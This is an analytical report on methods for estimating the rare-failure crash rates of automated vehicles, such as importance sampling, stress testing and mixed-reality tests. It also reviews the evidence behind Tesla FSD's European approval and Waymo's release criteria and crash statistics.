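Suppose a crash happens only if another driver cuts in sharply and then brakes hard. In real traffic, one run in 1,000 includes such a cut-in, and one in 1,000 of those drivers then brakes hard, so the combination occurs once in a million runs. Engineers raise each probability to one in 10. The combination now occurs once in 100 runs, and they give each crash a weight of 1/100 for the cut-in times 1/100 for the braking, or 1/10,000.

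After 10,000 runs, the engineers can expect about 100 crashes. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives one in a million, the correct answer. The relative error is again about 10%, but the engineers needed 10,000 times fewer runs.

That 10% covers only the error due to chance. If drivers in the real city cut in sharply three times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, point out that the data needed on human driving are expensive to collect and often incomplete. They propose measuring what share of all possible situations leads to a crash, regardless of how often each situation occurs. This measure can help rank cars, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how many crashes to expect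 per million miles.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Michigan group's Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling in a simulation of whole journeys. At each moment, the simulator checks for a nearby vehicle that could endanger the test car. It scores each possible manoeuvre by multiplying how often real drivers make it by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. The simulator then makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the vehicle with the highest score, while the rest of the traffic drives normally.

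In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, the group used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the program learned only from the few that affected safety. They reported that the resulting tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain simulation.

The 2026 version of the simulator also models why people crash. Each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while, which leads to dangerous cut-ins and red-light violations. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of these mistakes until the simulated crashes matched real ones, so the similar rates are weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than they would otherwise be.

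Liu and colleagues ran the Autoware.Universe driving software for about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, with junctions, roundabouts and other traffic. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Many of the problems involved right of way. When another driver was clearly about to enter a roundabout without yielding, the software did not respond until the other vehicle was in the car's path.

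The test also exposed a fault that would have been hard to stage. At one small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The researchers reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

The result is weaker evidence that importance sampling works for a good driving system. At one crash every 332 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce as many. Importance sampling matters most for the safer car, whose remaining failures may also be of a different kind.

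### Subset simulation and adaptive stress testing

Subset simulation breaks a rare crash down into a series of more common steps. Engineers might first collect the runs in which the car comes within five metres of another vehicle, restart from those to find runs that come within three metres, and continue until some of them crash. If there are six steps and one run in 10 passes each, the probability of a crash is one in a million. Estimating that probability with a 10% error takes about 32,000 runs in the ideal case and more in practice, because runs that restart from the same point resemble each other.

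With subset simulation, engineers don't have to know beforehand which behaviour to make more common, but they need a measure that changes gradually as a crash gets closer. The method therefore helps little, like extreme value theory, with failures that have no milder version.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to choose disturbances one after another, such as a pedestrian's hesitation or an error in a measured distance. The program is rewarded for causing a crash and penalized for using unlikely disturbances, so it tends to find plausible ways for the car to fail. This gives engineers failures to fix, but it doesn't measure how often the car would crash. The method could find split-second failures if engineers let the program disturb the car's perception as well as the traffic.

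### Errors that begin in the car's own perception

The published Michigan tests would miss many of the split-second failures described earlier. In the Autoware tests, Liu and colleagues gave the software the true position of every object, so it could not overlook a cyclist or lose track of her behind a van, though it could still misjudge what another driver would do.

Realistic camera input alone would not solve the problem, because the simulator makes only the behaviour of other vehicles more dangerous. It also estimates whether a manoeuvre would cause a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the test car. It therefore does not target situations that a person would handle easily, even if the test car fails in them.

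Suppose a car has two equally likely kinds of crash, each with a probability of one in a million per run. One begins when another driver cuts in, and the other when the car's software loses track of a pedestrian. Engineers make the first happen once in 100 runs and leave the second unchanged. After 10,000 runs, they will probably have seen about 100 crashes of the first kind and, with 99% probability, none of the second. Once they correct for the increased frequency of the first kind, their estimate of the total crash rate will be about half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%.

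If by bad luck one crash of the second kind does occur, it will have a weight of about 1, as much as 10,000 of the others combined, and the estimate will be about 50 times too high. The method is unbiased, as the Michigan researchers say, but this only means that its estimates are correct on average over thousands of repeated studies. Someone who can do only one study can still get an estimate that is far off.

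Engineers could deal with this by making the test car's perception errors more common too. The Michigan simulator already includes lapses of attention by human drivers, and engineers could add perception errors in a similar way. For example, driving logs might show that the software loses a cyclist for half a second in one encounter out of 10,000. If engineers inject this fault into one simulated encounter out of 10, it occurs 1,000 times as often as in the logs, so each affected run gets a weight of 1/1,000. If 10,000 simulated encounters then produce 20 collisions, all in affected runs, the estimated rate is one collision in 500,000 encounters.

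This calculation depends on the logs, which may omit cyclists that the software never detected. The engineers also have to inject the lapses where they would actually happen. If the software mostly loses cyclists when they ride close to parked vans, random lapses on open road will make the fault look less dangerous than it is. A simulator that produces camera images could show where the lapses occur, if those images cause the same mistakes as real ones.

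### Whether simulated failures match real ones

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this with a small model car on indoor tracks. They drove the same course with obstacles in four ways:

- the real car on the real track
- everything in simulation
- the real car moving on the track while its software received simulated sensor data
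- the real car with simulated obstacles inserted into its live camera or lidar data, which the researchers call mixed reality

The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

| Course and software | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles near turns, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
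| Obstacles near turns, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulation missed real failures of the modular software and, on the same course, produced failures of the end-to-end software that did not happen in reality. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular software the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both on the real track and in simulation, so its earlier failures came from perception. The simulated sensor data had been too clean to cause them.

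The experiment was small, and a difference of four failures to none in eight runs would arise by chance about one time in 13. The end-to-end result of none to five is much harder to explain by chance. A laboratory model car also has simpler sensors than a real car, and the simulator was probably cruder than those of large developers. But the finding is directly relevant to the Michigan tests, which also gave the software the true positions.

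Mixed reality reproduced the outcomes best. It is also safer on a full-size track, because a car that hits a simulated pedestrian hurts nobody. Liu and colleagues used a similar arrangement at Mcity, with a real Lincoln and simulated traffic. In one run, the Lincoln had a green light and slowed for a simulated car running a red light, but still collided with it. They also bypassed perception, although the track's equipment can insert the simulated vehicles into the camera images.

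Tests with a real car are slow because they can't run faster than real time. If each run takes a minute, the 100 million runs needed to estimate a very low crash rate would take 190 years. Importance sampling needs only 10,000 runs, which would take a week of continuous driving, so it makes the estimate feasible with a real car and real sensors.

Developers can also train a network on recorded drives to generate the sensor data for a simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest adding such tools to their tests for end-to-end systems, with Nvidia's Omniverse and Cosmos as candidates. These tools can produce much more realistic images than a game engine, but realistic images don't necessarily cause the same errors as real ones. A generator trained mostly on ordinary scenes may leave out the unusual reflection that made the real software lose track of a cyclist. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that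 earlier work on making simulated images more realistic mostly tested parts of the software separately, which can miss failures that arise when perception, planning and control work together.

Developers can check a learned simulator against failures recorded on the road. They rebuild each failure in the simulator, run the software version that was in the car, and count how often it makes the same mistake. They should also rebuild drives that went well, because a simulator that makes the software fail everywhere would reproduce every recorded failure too. If the simulator reproduces 20 out of 20 recorded failures, developers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 14% of failures like those. The check can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has recorded yet.

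## Judging a manufacturer's evidence before approval

A regulator usually has to judge evidence collected by the manufacturer. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government checks them once they are on the road. In the European Union, an authority must approve a car or system before it goes on the road, as the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains. Tesla has published much of the evidence it assembled for the European approval of FSD, so outsiders can check what it proves about split-second failures.

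### The exemption route

UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for supervised systems in Europe, and FSD breaks several of them. Tesla asked for exemptions so that FSD could:

- start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, on any road, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel
- start those manoeuvres even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention
- corner harder than the rules allow
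- drive faster than the speed limit it has detected, to match the surrounding traffic

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets a national authority approve technology that conflicts with existing rules. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current rules require. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD this way on April 10, 2026. The approval is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands, but other member states may recognise it.

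A committee of member states decides whether to approve Tesla's FSD for the whole EU. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population. The committee has met twice without voting, and the European Commission has moved its next meeting from December 1 to December 15, 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU delays meeting on Tesla’s assisted self-driving system* (2026). Nearly a dozen countries, of which Italy is the most populous, have followed the Netherlands in approving FSD. If the committee rejects it, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it will end too, as the Danish road authority explained in TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026).

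Under Article 39, FSD must be as safe as the current rules require, so the closest comparison would be with a supervised system that follows those rules, for example by making drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla instead compares FSD mainly with people driving Teslas themselves.

### Fleet collision rates

Tesla's largest study covers 1.9 billion miles that North American owners drove with FSD from January to October 2025. It counts a collision as "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, and as "minor" if none deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The table gives major collisions per million miles. All the manually driven Teslas in the table have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

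| Type of road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main road (arterial) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

FSD's crash rate was 40% to 69% lower than North American drivers'. Compared with European drivers, who crash less, FSD has no advantage on highways and almost none on local roads. RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so neither comparison directly shows how FSD performs in Europe.

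Tesla also compares FSD with its oldest cars, which have no active safety features, and finds 71% to 90% fewer major collisions with FSD. This comparison is less relevant to approval, since a European who buys a new car without FSD still gets emergency braking.

FSD's advantage looks much smaller when the results are separated by type of road. Across all roads, its crash rate was 61% lower than that of manually driven Teslas in North America. But owners used FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarer. If the manual miles had been spread across the four types of road in the same way as the FSD miles, the gap would have been 49%.

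Tesla says it could not adjust for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, or driving difficulty. Suppose rain makes a mile four times as dangerous, and rainy miles make up 10% of manual driving but only 2% of FSD driving because owners switch the system off. FSD's collision rate would then be 18% lower even if it were no safer than manual driving. That would not explain the whole gap, but several such effects could explain much of it. Tesla therefore describes its results as associations rather than proof that FSD caused the difference.

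Tesla's definition of a collision can leave out a fatal crash. When a 1,900 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h (50 × 75 / 1,975). Hard braking during the same 150 milliseconds would slow it by another 4 km/h, for a total of about 6 km/h, which is below Tesla's 8 km/h threshold. The crash would not appear in Tesla's figures unless the impact set off a restraint.

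### Emergency braking and other surrogate measures

Tesla had too few European miles to compare collision rates there, so it used surrogate measures, including emergency braking, hard braking, sharp cornering, and horn and indicator use. In North America, automatic emergency braking activated 73% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving. In Europe, where Tesla's own engineering drivers supervised FSD, the rate was 70% to 97% lower on three of the four road types.

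On local access roads, the European rate was slightly higher with FSD than with ordinary drivers, at 683 activations per million miles compared with 654. The FSD figure comes from only 37 activations in 54,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 481 to 941. Tesla also points out that the drives included several software versions. The data therefore can't show an advantage on the small streets where a child might run out from between parked cars.

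Emergency braking activated 69 times in about 960,000 European miles with FSD. Tesla describes this braking as a last resort and says each activation represents a real risk of a crash. Some may have been false alarms, but a regulator looking for split-second failures should ask to see all 69 recordings. The count also leaves out any pedestrian whom both FSD and the emergency braking failed to detect.

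Seven road safety researchers told Reuters that Tesla's data did not prove FSD prevents fatal crashes, according to Babel's *Reuters: Tesla is pressuring EU regulators to approve its FSD autopilot system*. One of their objections was that Tesla had compared its trained drivers with ordinary owners. Tesla says these drivers show the software's true performance because they intervene as little as possible. That argument is reasonable for counting hard braking by the software but weak for counting horn use, since only the driver can sound the horn.

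### The 793,000 engineering miles

Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove FSD for more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a major or minor collision due to FSD's performance. By the zero-failure bound (three divided by the miles), the rate of such collisions is at most about one every 264,000 miles, with 95% confidence. Tesla also gives a total of 993,940 miles for all the European countries it tested, which would lower the bound to about one every 331,000 miles.

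Europeans driving Teslas themselves had a major or minor collision about once every 850,000 miles, according to Tesla's fleet data. At that rate, drivers would have about a 40% chance of covering 793,000 miles without one. The system's collision-free record over that distance is therefore compatible with it being better than those drivers, equally good, or up to three times worse.

Tesla's own staff provide an even more useful comparison. Trained operators drove about 1.95 million miles in Europe without FSD while collecting training data, and they had no collisions either. Careful professionals may crash very rarely whether or not the software is on.

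Like the fleet collision rates, the bound applies to the car and the driver together. To assess the software alone, a regulator would need to know how many times drivers took over on those miles, and would need a simulation of what would have happened each time if the driver had not.

The words "due to FSD performance" also require someone to judge whether the system was at fault in a collision. If the car stops for no reason and another driver hits it from behind, the collision could be classified either way.

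### The 230,000 scenario tests

Tesla also drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. It chose routes with many difficult features and says it had not trained FSD on any of them. Each encounter with a feature, such as a roundabout or a traffic light, counted as a test. FSD passed if it handled the encounter safely and legally without a takeover. It failed if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

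Takeovers count as failures in these tests, unlike in the engineering miles. FSD failed 2,267 of 233,021 tests, or about one in 103. The failure rate varied greatly between features.

| Feature | Tests | Failed | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane to avoid | 1,329 | 95 | 14 tests |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 14 tests |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 40 tests |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 94 tests |
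| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 128 tests |
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 295 tests |

Tesla reports no "safety-critical" events in any of the tests. Its test criteria define a pass and a fail but not a safety-critical event. In its study of lane changes, Tesla uses the term for minor collisions, forward collision warnings and emergency braking. If the term means the same here, a test in which the driver brakes for a pedestrian before the car sounds a warning would count as an ordinary failure, even if a safety-critical event might have followed. The 161 failures at pedestrian crossings could include anything from an awkward stop to a pedestrian the software never detected.

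The zero-failure bound for 230,000 tests is one safety-critical event in about 77,000 tests. Tesla lists 611 runs of the six routes, with about 380 tests per run and a total distance of about 14,200 miles. The bound is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because it allows one event about every 200 runs, or every 4,700 miles.

The repeated routes weaken the evidence further. FSD may have passed the same traffic light in Barcelona 184 times, but that is much weaker evidence of how it would handle a light facing the evening sun in another city than of how it handles that one. Only about 9% of the tests took place in rain. Tesla says the routes are meant to stress the system, not to represent ordinary driving, so neither the failure rate nor the bound applies directly to owners' journeys.

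### Judging the car or the whole arrangement

Tesla argues that regulators should judge the whole supervised arrangement: the software, the driver, the camera that monitors the driver, the warnings and the instructions for owners. On this view, FSD's safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" because drivers are there to correct its mistakes. RDW takes a similar position. In April it said strict driver monitoring made FSD safer than other driver assistance systems, but RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, claimed only that FSD was "at least as safe".

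The argument is fair for a system that owners may use only under supervision. But if the driver is part of the safety case, the regulator needs evidence about drivers as good as the evidence about the software. Tesla offers several studies of attention. In one, cabin cameras recorded engineering drivers in Europe during 16,013 lane changes with FSD. About 92% of the drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the car's screen before crossing the line. Tesla says drives by people without such training gave consistent results.

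In another study, Tesla counted how often its cars had told North American owners to look at the road in the seven seconds before a lane change. Over two months, this happened before only 0.6% of 513 million lane changes, or about 3 million. Tesla's third exemption would let FSD start a manoeuvre at such a moment, when the driver is least likely to catch a sudden error.

Tesla also reports that drivers using FSD on highways had a third as many fatigue events per mile. None of these studies measures whether a driver can stop a split-second failure. In the Swedish track experiments, the drivers who crashed were looking straight at the obstacle.

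### Objections about speeding

Much of the political dispute concerns deliberate speeding, which has little to do with rare errors. Drivers can set FSD to exceed the speed limit. Traficom says they can do so by up to 50%, but not above Finland's motorway limit of 120 km/h. In April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against FSD unless Tesla removed this option. Denmark's road authority replied that drivers are responsible for obeying the limit. Estonia approved FSD on similar grounds but remained concerned about speeding.

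Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that Germany now supports EU approval of FSD on the basis of an agreement with Tesla that the system may drive up to 10% above the speed limit. Tesla also offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving because the German transport ministry considered the current name misleading. France had similar concerns about speeding and driver attention but has since signalled that it might support approval after changes.

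Tesla's evidence on speed comes from 708 European samples in which FSD was driving above the detected limit. After leaving out low speeds, Tesla found that FSD drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in 98% of cases. But every sample had to include another vehicle travelling in the same direction, so the study can't show what speed FSD chooses on an empty road.

A lower speed would shorten the braking distance, which would help with some brief failures. But it would do little for a driver who has half a second to correct a swerve, so a compromise on speed would leave the other objections largely unanswered.

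### Objections about brief failures

Traficom's concerns relate more closely to split-second failures. It has examined what happens when FSD suddenly makes a mistake, or when the car becomes unstable on a slippery road at high speed. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must first take hold of it, possibly while it is turning, and still watch the traffic. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped steering wheel that may be harder to grip.

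This objection is most convincing for sideways errors. Holding the wheel made no clear difference in the Swedish experiments, but those drivers faced an obstacle ahead. In the earlier example of a car swerving towards a neighbouring vehicle one metre away, the driver had 0.7 seconds to begin correcting. If moving a hand to the wheel takes half a second, the driver has 0.2 seconds left to notice the swerve and decide what to do.

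Tesla's request to corner harder could leave the driver less time, because a limit on sideways acceleration also limits how quickly a wrong steering command can move the car. The earlier example assumed 2 m/s². At 3 m/s², which Tesla treats as the regulatory threshold, the driver would have 0.58 seconds, and at 4 m/s², 0.5 seconds. Tesla says FSD "already rarely exceeds" the threshold, but according to its own data, FSD exceeded it 365 times per 1,000 miles on North American roads other than highways, or more than once every three miles. Most of these events were presumably ordinary bends and turns, and manual drivers exceeded the threshold more than twice as often.

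Traficom also asked about overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the cameras' view. But its overall opinion of FSD was positive, and in June it said that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and reacts faster in many situations. That speed also makes the driver's job harder, because drivers who react more slowly than the software have to anticipate its mistakes.

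The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, put questions to RDW in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked how much hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions, whether the monitoring system can tell that a driver is holding a phone, and whether anyone had tested FSD at night. It also asked how RDW had dealt with the American investigation into FSD's late warnings in glare and fog, and with drivers' tendency to rely too much on such systems after weeks or months of use.

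### What the UN rules add

Under Regulation 171, approval of a supervised system requires more than the manufacturer's statistics. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and development process, and tests the system on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must then monitor the system in use and report on it. These steps can reveal different problems. An audit might have caught the rule in Uber's software that discarded a pedestrian's motion history, and a track test might have shown its effect. Monitoring can pick up failures that nobody thought to test for.

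The new UN rules for automated driving, which cover systems that drive without supervision, also combine audits, track tests, road tests and monitoring. They rely heavily on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. EVXL's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) Set for Netherlands Approval on April 10* (2026) reports that the draft, approved in January 2026, replaced detailed hardware requirements with this approach. The Dutch approval is for a supervised system and is based on Regulation 171 and Article 39, although EVXL credits the change in the UN draft with opening the way for FSD. Under the rules for automated driving, Tesla could not count on an attentive driver to correct the software.

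Tesla's published evidence covers only part of what such an assessment needs. For its track testing, Tesla published a video of successful runs without a takeover, but no count of the runs that went badly. RDW says it filled this gap with more than 1,000 of its own test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. It also checked how Tesla collected its data and had its own experts review the statistics.

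Even a substantial test programme would struggle to find a rare failure. For example, 1,000 runs without a failure would only show that the failure rate is probably below about one in 333.

Outsiders can't check how FSD performed, because RDW has not published its full results, partly to protect commercial secrets. Playtech's *Tesla a făcut presiuni asupra autorităților europene pentru aprobarea conducerii automate* (2026) summarises correspondence, obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla questioned the need for inspectors to attend tests and proposed using its own reports instead. RDW accepted remote monitoring for some activities but denies that Tesla compromised its independence. The correspondence does not show that FSD is unsafe, but it makes the unpublished results more important.

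RDW has also changed Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. In June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since approval without "any relevant incidents". If that means no major collisions, it is encouraging, because Europeans driving Teslas themselves would have had about four over that distance. But RDW did not define "relevant incidents" or say whether FSD was driving for all of those kilometres.

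### Questions for any approval file

- What counts as a collision, and would hitting a pedestrian meet the definition?
- Who decided which collisions were the system's fault, and can an outsider review the ones they excluded?
- How many takeovers occurred, and what would have happened without them?
- Were the drivers trained staff or ordinary owners?
- How many separate drives, places and miles produced the reported number of tests?
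- Would the comparison group have been likely to achieve the same clean record?
- Did the tests use the software that customers will receive, in the fog, glare, rain and darkness they will meet?
- Has anyone measured whether ordinary drivers, with their hands off the wheel, can correct a sudden steering error in time?
- Which tests did the regulator run itself, and where are the results?

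## Removing the test driver and monitoring the fleet

When a company takes the test driver out of the car, every dangerous error the software makes becomes a crash unless a backup system or another road user prevents it:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share the backup misses × share other people fail to avoid

Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 100,000 miles, a backup system catches 9 in 10, and other people avoid half of the rest. Without a test driver, the car will crash once every 2 million miles. With a test driver who stops 59 out of 60 of the remaining errors, it would crash once every 120 million miles, so removing the driver makes crashes 60 times as frequent.

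As with the second person in a test car, a backup helps less if it misses the same hazards as the main software. Other people's reactions also help less with the fastest errors, because a cyclist beside a car that suddenly swerves has no more time to react than its driver would have had.

Passengers in Tesla's Cybercab can't take the test driver's place either, because the two-seat robotaxi has no steering wheel or brake pedal. It began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that a car without these controls meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

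Driverless operation does make a safety record easier to interpret, because no test driver's corrections are mixed into it.

### Why remote staff are too slow

Robotaxi companies employ people who can help a car from a distance. SAE's standard distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the software, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates. Waymo uses remote assistance, and its software contacts an agent when it needs help interpreting an unusual scene.

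The car has to ask for a remote operator's help, and in a split-second failure the software usually doesn't detect that anything is wrong. Even an operator who was already watching would probably be too late. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes a second to respond and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the car, the correction arrives after 1.3 seconds. A driver has only 0.7 seconds to begin correcting a swerve towards a car one metre away. A company would also need one operator watching each car, and those operators would have the same trouble staying alert as test drivers do.

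In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). At 7 m/s², that much braking takes about 0.7 seconds, so the imaginary remote operator's command would have arrived after the collision.

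Tesla also uses remote driving, but only at speeds below 10 mph, according to TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). In July 2025, a remote operator took over a robotaxi that would not move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston, in July 2026.

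By November the count of crashes under remote driving had reached five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla (Motorhead, 2026). In four of them, the car had already stopped or become unable to continue when the operator took control. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Remote driving can free a stuck car, but it adds a new source of mistakes and does not help with an error that is over in a second.

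### Waymo's release criteria

Nobody can catch a brief error once the test driver is gone, so a company has to decide beforehand whether such errors are rare enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses for this decision. Waymo applies them to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

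| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, with the likelihood and worst plausible harm of each |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in and how much harm could follow |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model human driver |
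| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human rates |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| 7. Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
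| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Each reported bug, graded by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| 11. Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| 12. Field safety | New hazards found in operation, which can lead Waymo to suspend the service |

Waymo sets the targets for a release before evaluating it. The specialist in charge of each method then writes a report on the release, a committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve it. The board also sets the conditions of the release, such as which weather it covers and how many miles the fleet may drive in each city.

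Four of the criteria are most relevant to split-second failures. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger. This is a demanding test of quick reactions, but it covers only conflicts that someone else starts, so it would not cover a Waymo car that swerves for no reason.

Predicted collision risk also covers the car's own mistakes. Waymo uses real collisions, near collisions and counterfactual replays from testing and earlier operation to predict a collision rate, which it compares with an adjusted human rate. The prediction leaves out any error that has never appeared in this data.

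The bug criterion can cover errors that did no harm. If the software loses track of a cyclist for half a second on an empty street, the engineers have to grade the bug by what it could have done in traffic. A person or program has to notice the lapse first, which is why the log searches matter so much.

To estimate what Waymo has not yet found, reviewers applying the high-severity criterion consider how often new kinds of dangerous situation still turn up. Favarò and colleagues don't explain how Waymo turns this into a judgement, but statisticians have a simple method, the Good–Turing estimate. If engineers have recorded 1,000 dangerous events, and 20 of them belong to kinds seen only once, about 2% (20/1,000) of future events will be of kinds nobody has recorded.

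Favarò and colleagues don't publish the thresholds a release has to meet. They argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. They say that no criterion outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release or restricted one already on the road. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo examines but can't tell how good the results have to be, or whether the board has ever approved a release that looked weak on one criterion.

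Waymo can also catch faults by rolling out updates gradually. Suppose an update adds a fault that causes a collision every 200,000 miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet drives about 550,000 miles a day, so if every car got the update at once, the fault would cause nearly three collisions a day. If 5% of the cars got it first, it would cause about one a week, and Waymo could stop the rollout. But a fault that causes a collision every 20 million miles would have only about a 2% chance of causing one in those cars within two weeks.

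### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026 came mostly from Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million). Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of each city. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The intervals below are calculated from Waymo's counts using the Poisson model, with the human figure taken as exact.

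| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
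| Injury, front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Waymo now has enough data to show a reduction in every category in the table, but still not in deaths alone, which it counts together with serious injuries. It also has too few miles in some cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same result.

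A car that brakes hard for nothing is likely to be hit from behind. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. Although this difference might suggest needless braking, Waymo's total of 88 is close to what we would see if its cars almost never ran into anyone and other drivers ran into them as often as they run into each other. Each such crash usually has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so human drivers would be hit in roughly half of the 169 front-to-rear injury crashes expected with them, or about 85. Waymo's cars may still brake needlessly, but if this causes many injury crashes, something else must be offsetting them.

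Several features of the human benchmark could favour Waymo. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. To account for the old cars, a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used a separate benchmark for recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the recent models.

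Two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers also found fewer crashes. The first, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. The second, covering 56.7 million miles, separated crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at junctions. The later, larger dataset shows the same pattern. Waymo's involvement in all three studies is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check much of the work because Waymo publishes its mileage and the federal report number for each crash. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large overall reduction.

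The comparison excludes freeways and also crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, though brief errors could cause some of those. If a Waymo swerved and a van hit a lamp post while avoiding it, Waymo might have to report the crash to the government, but the comparison would exclude it. Waymo's reason is that police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles.

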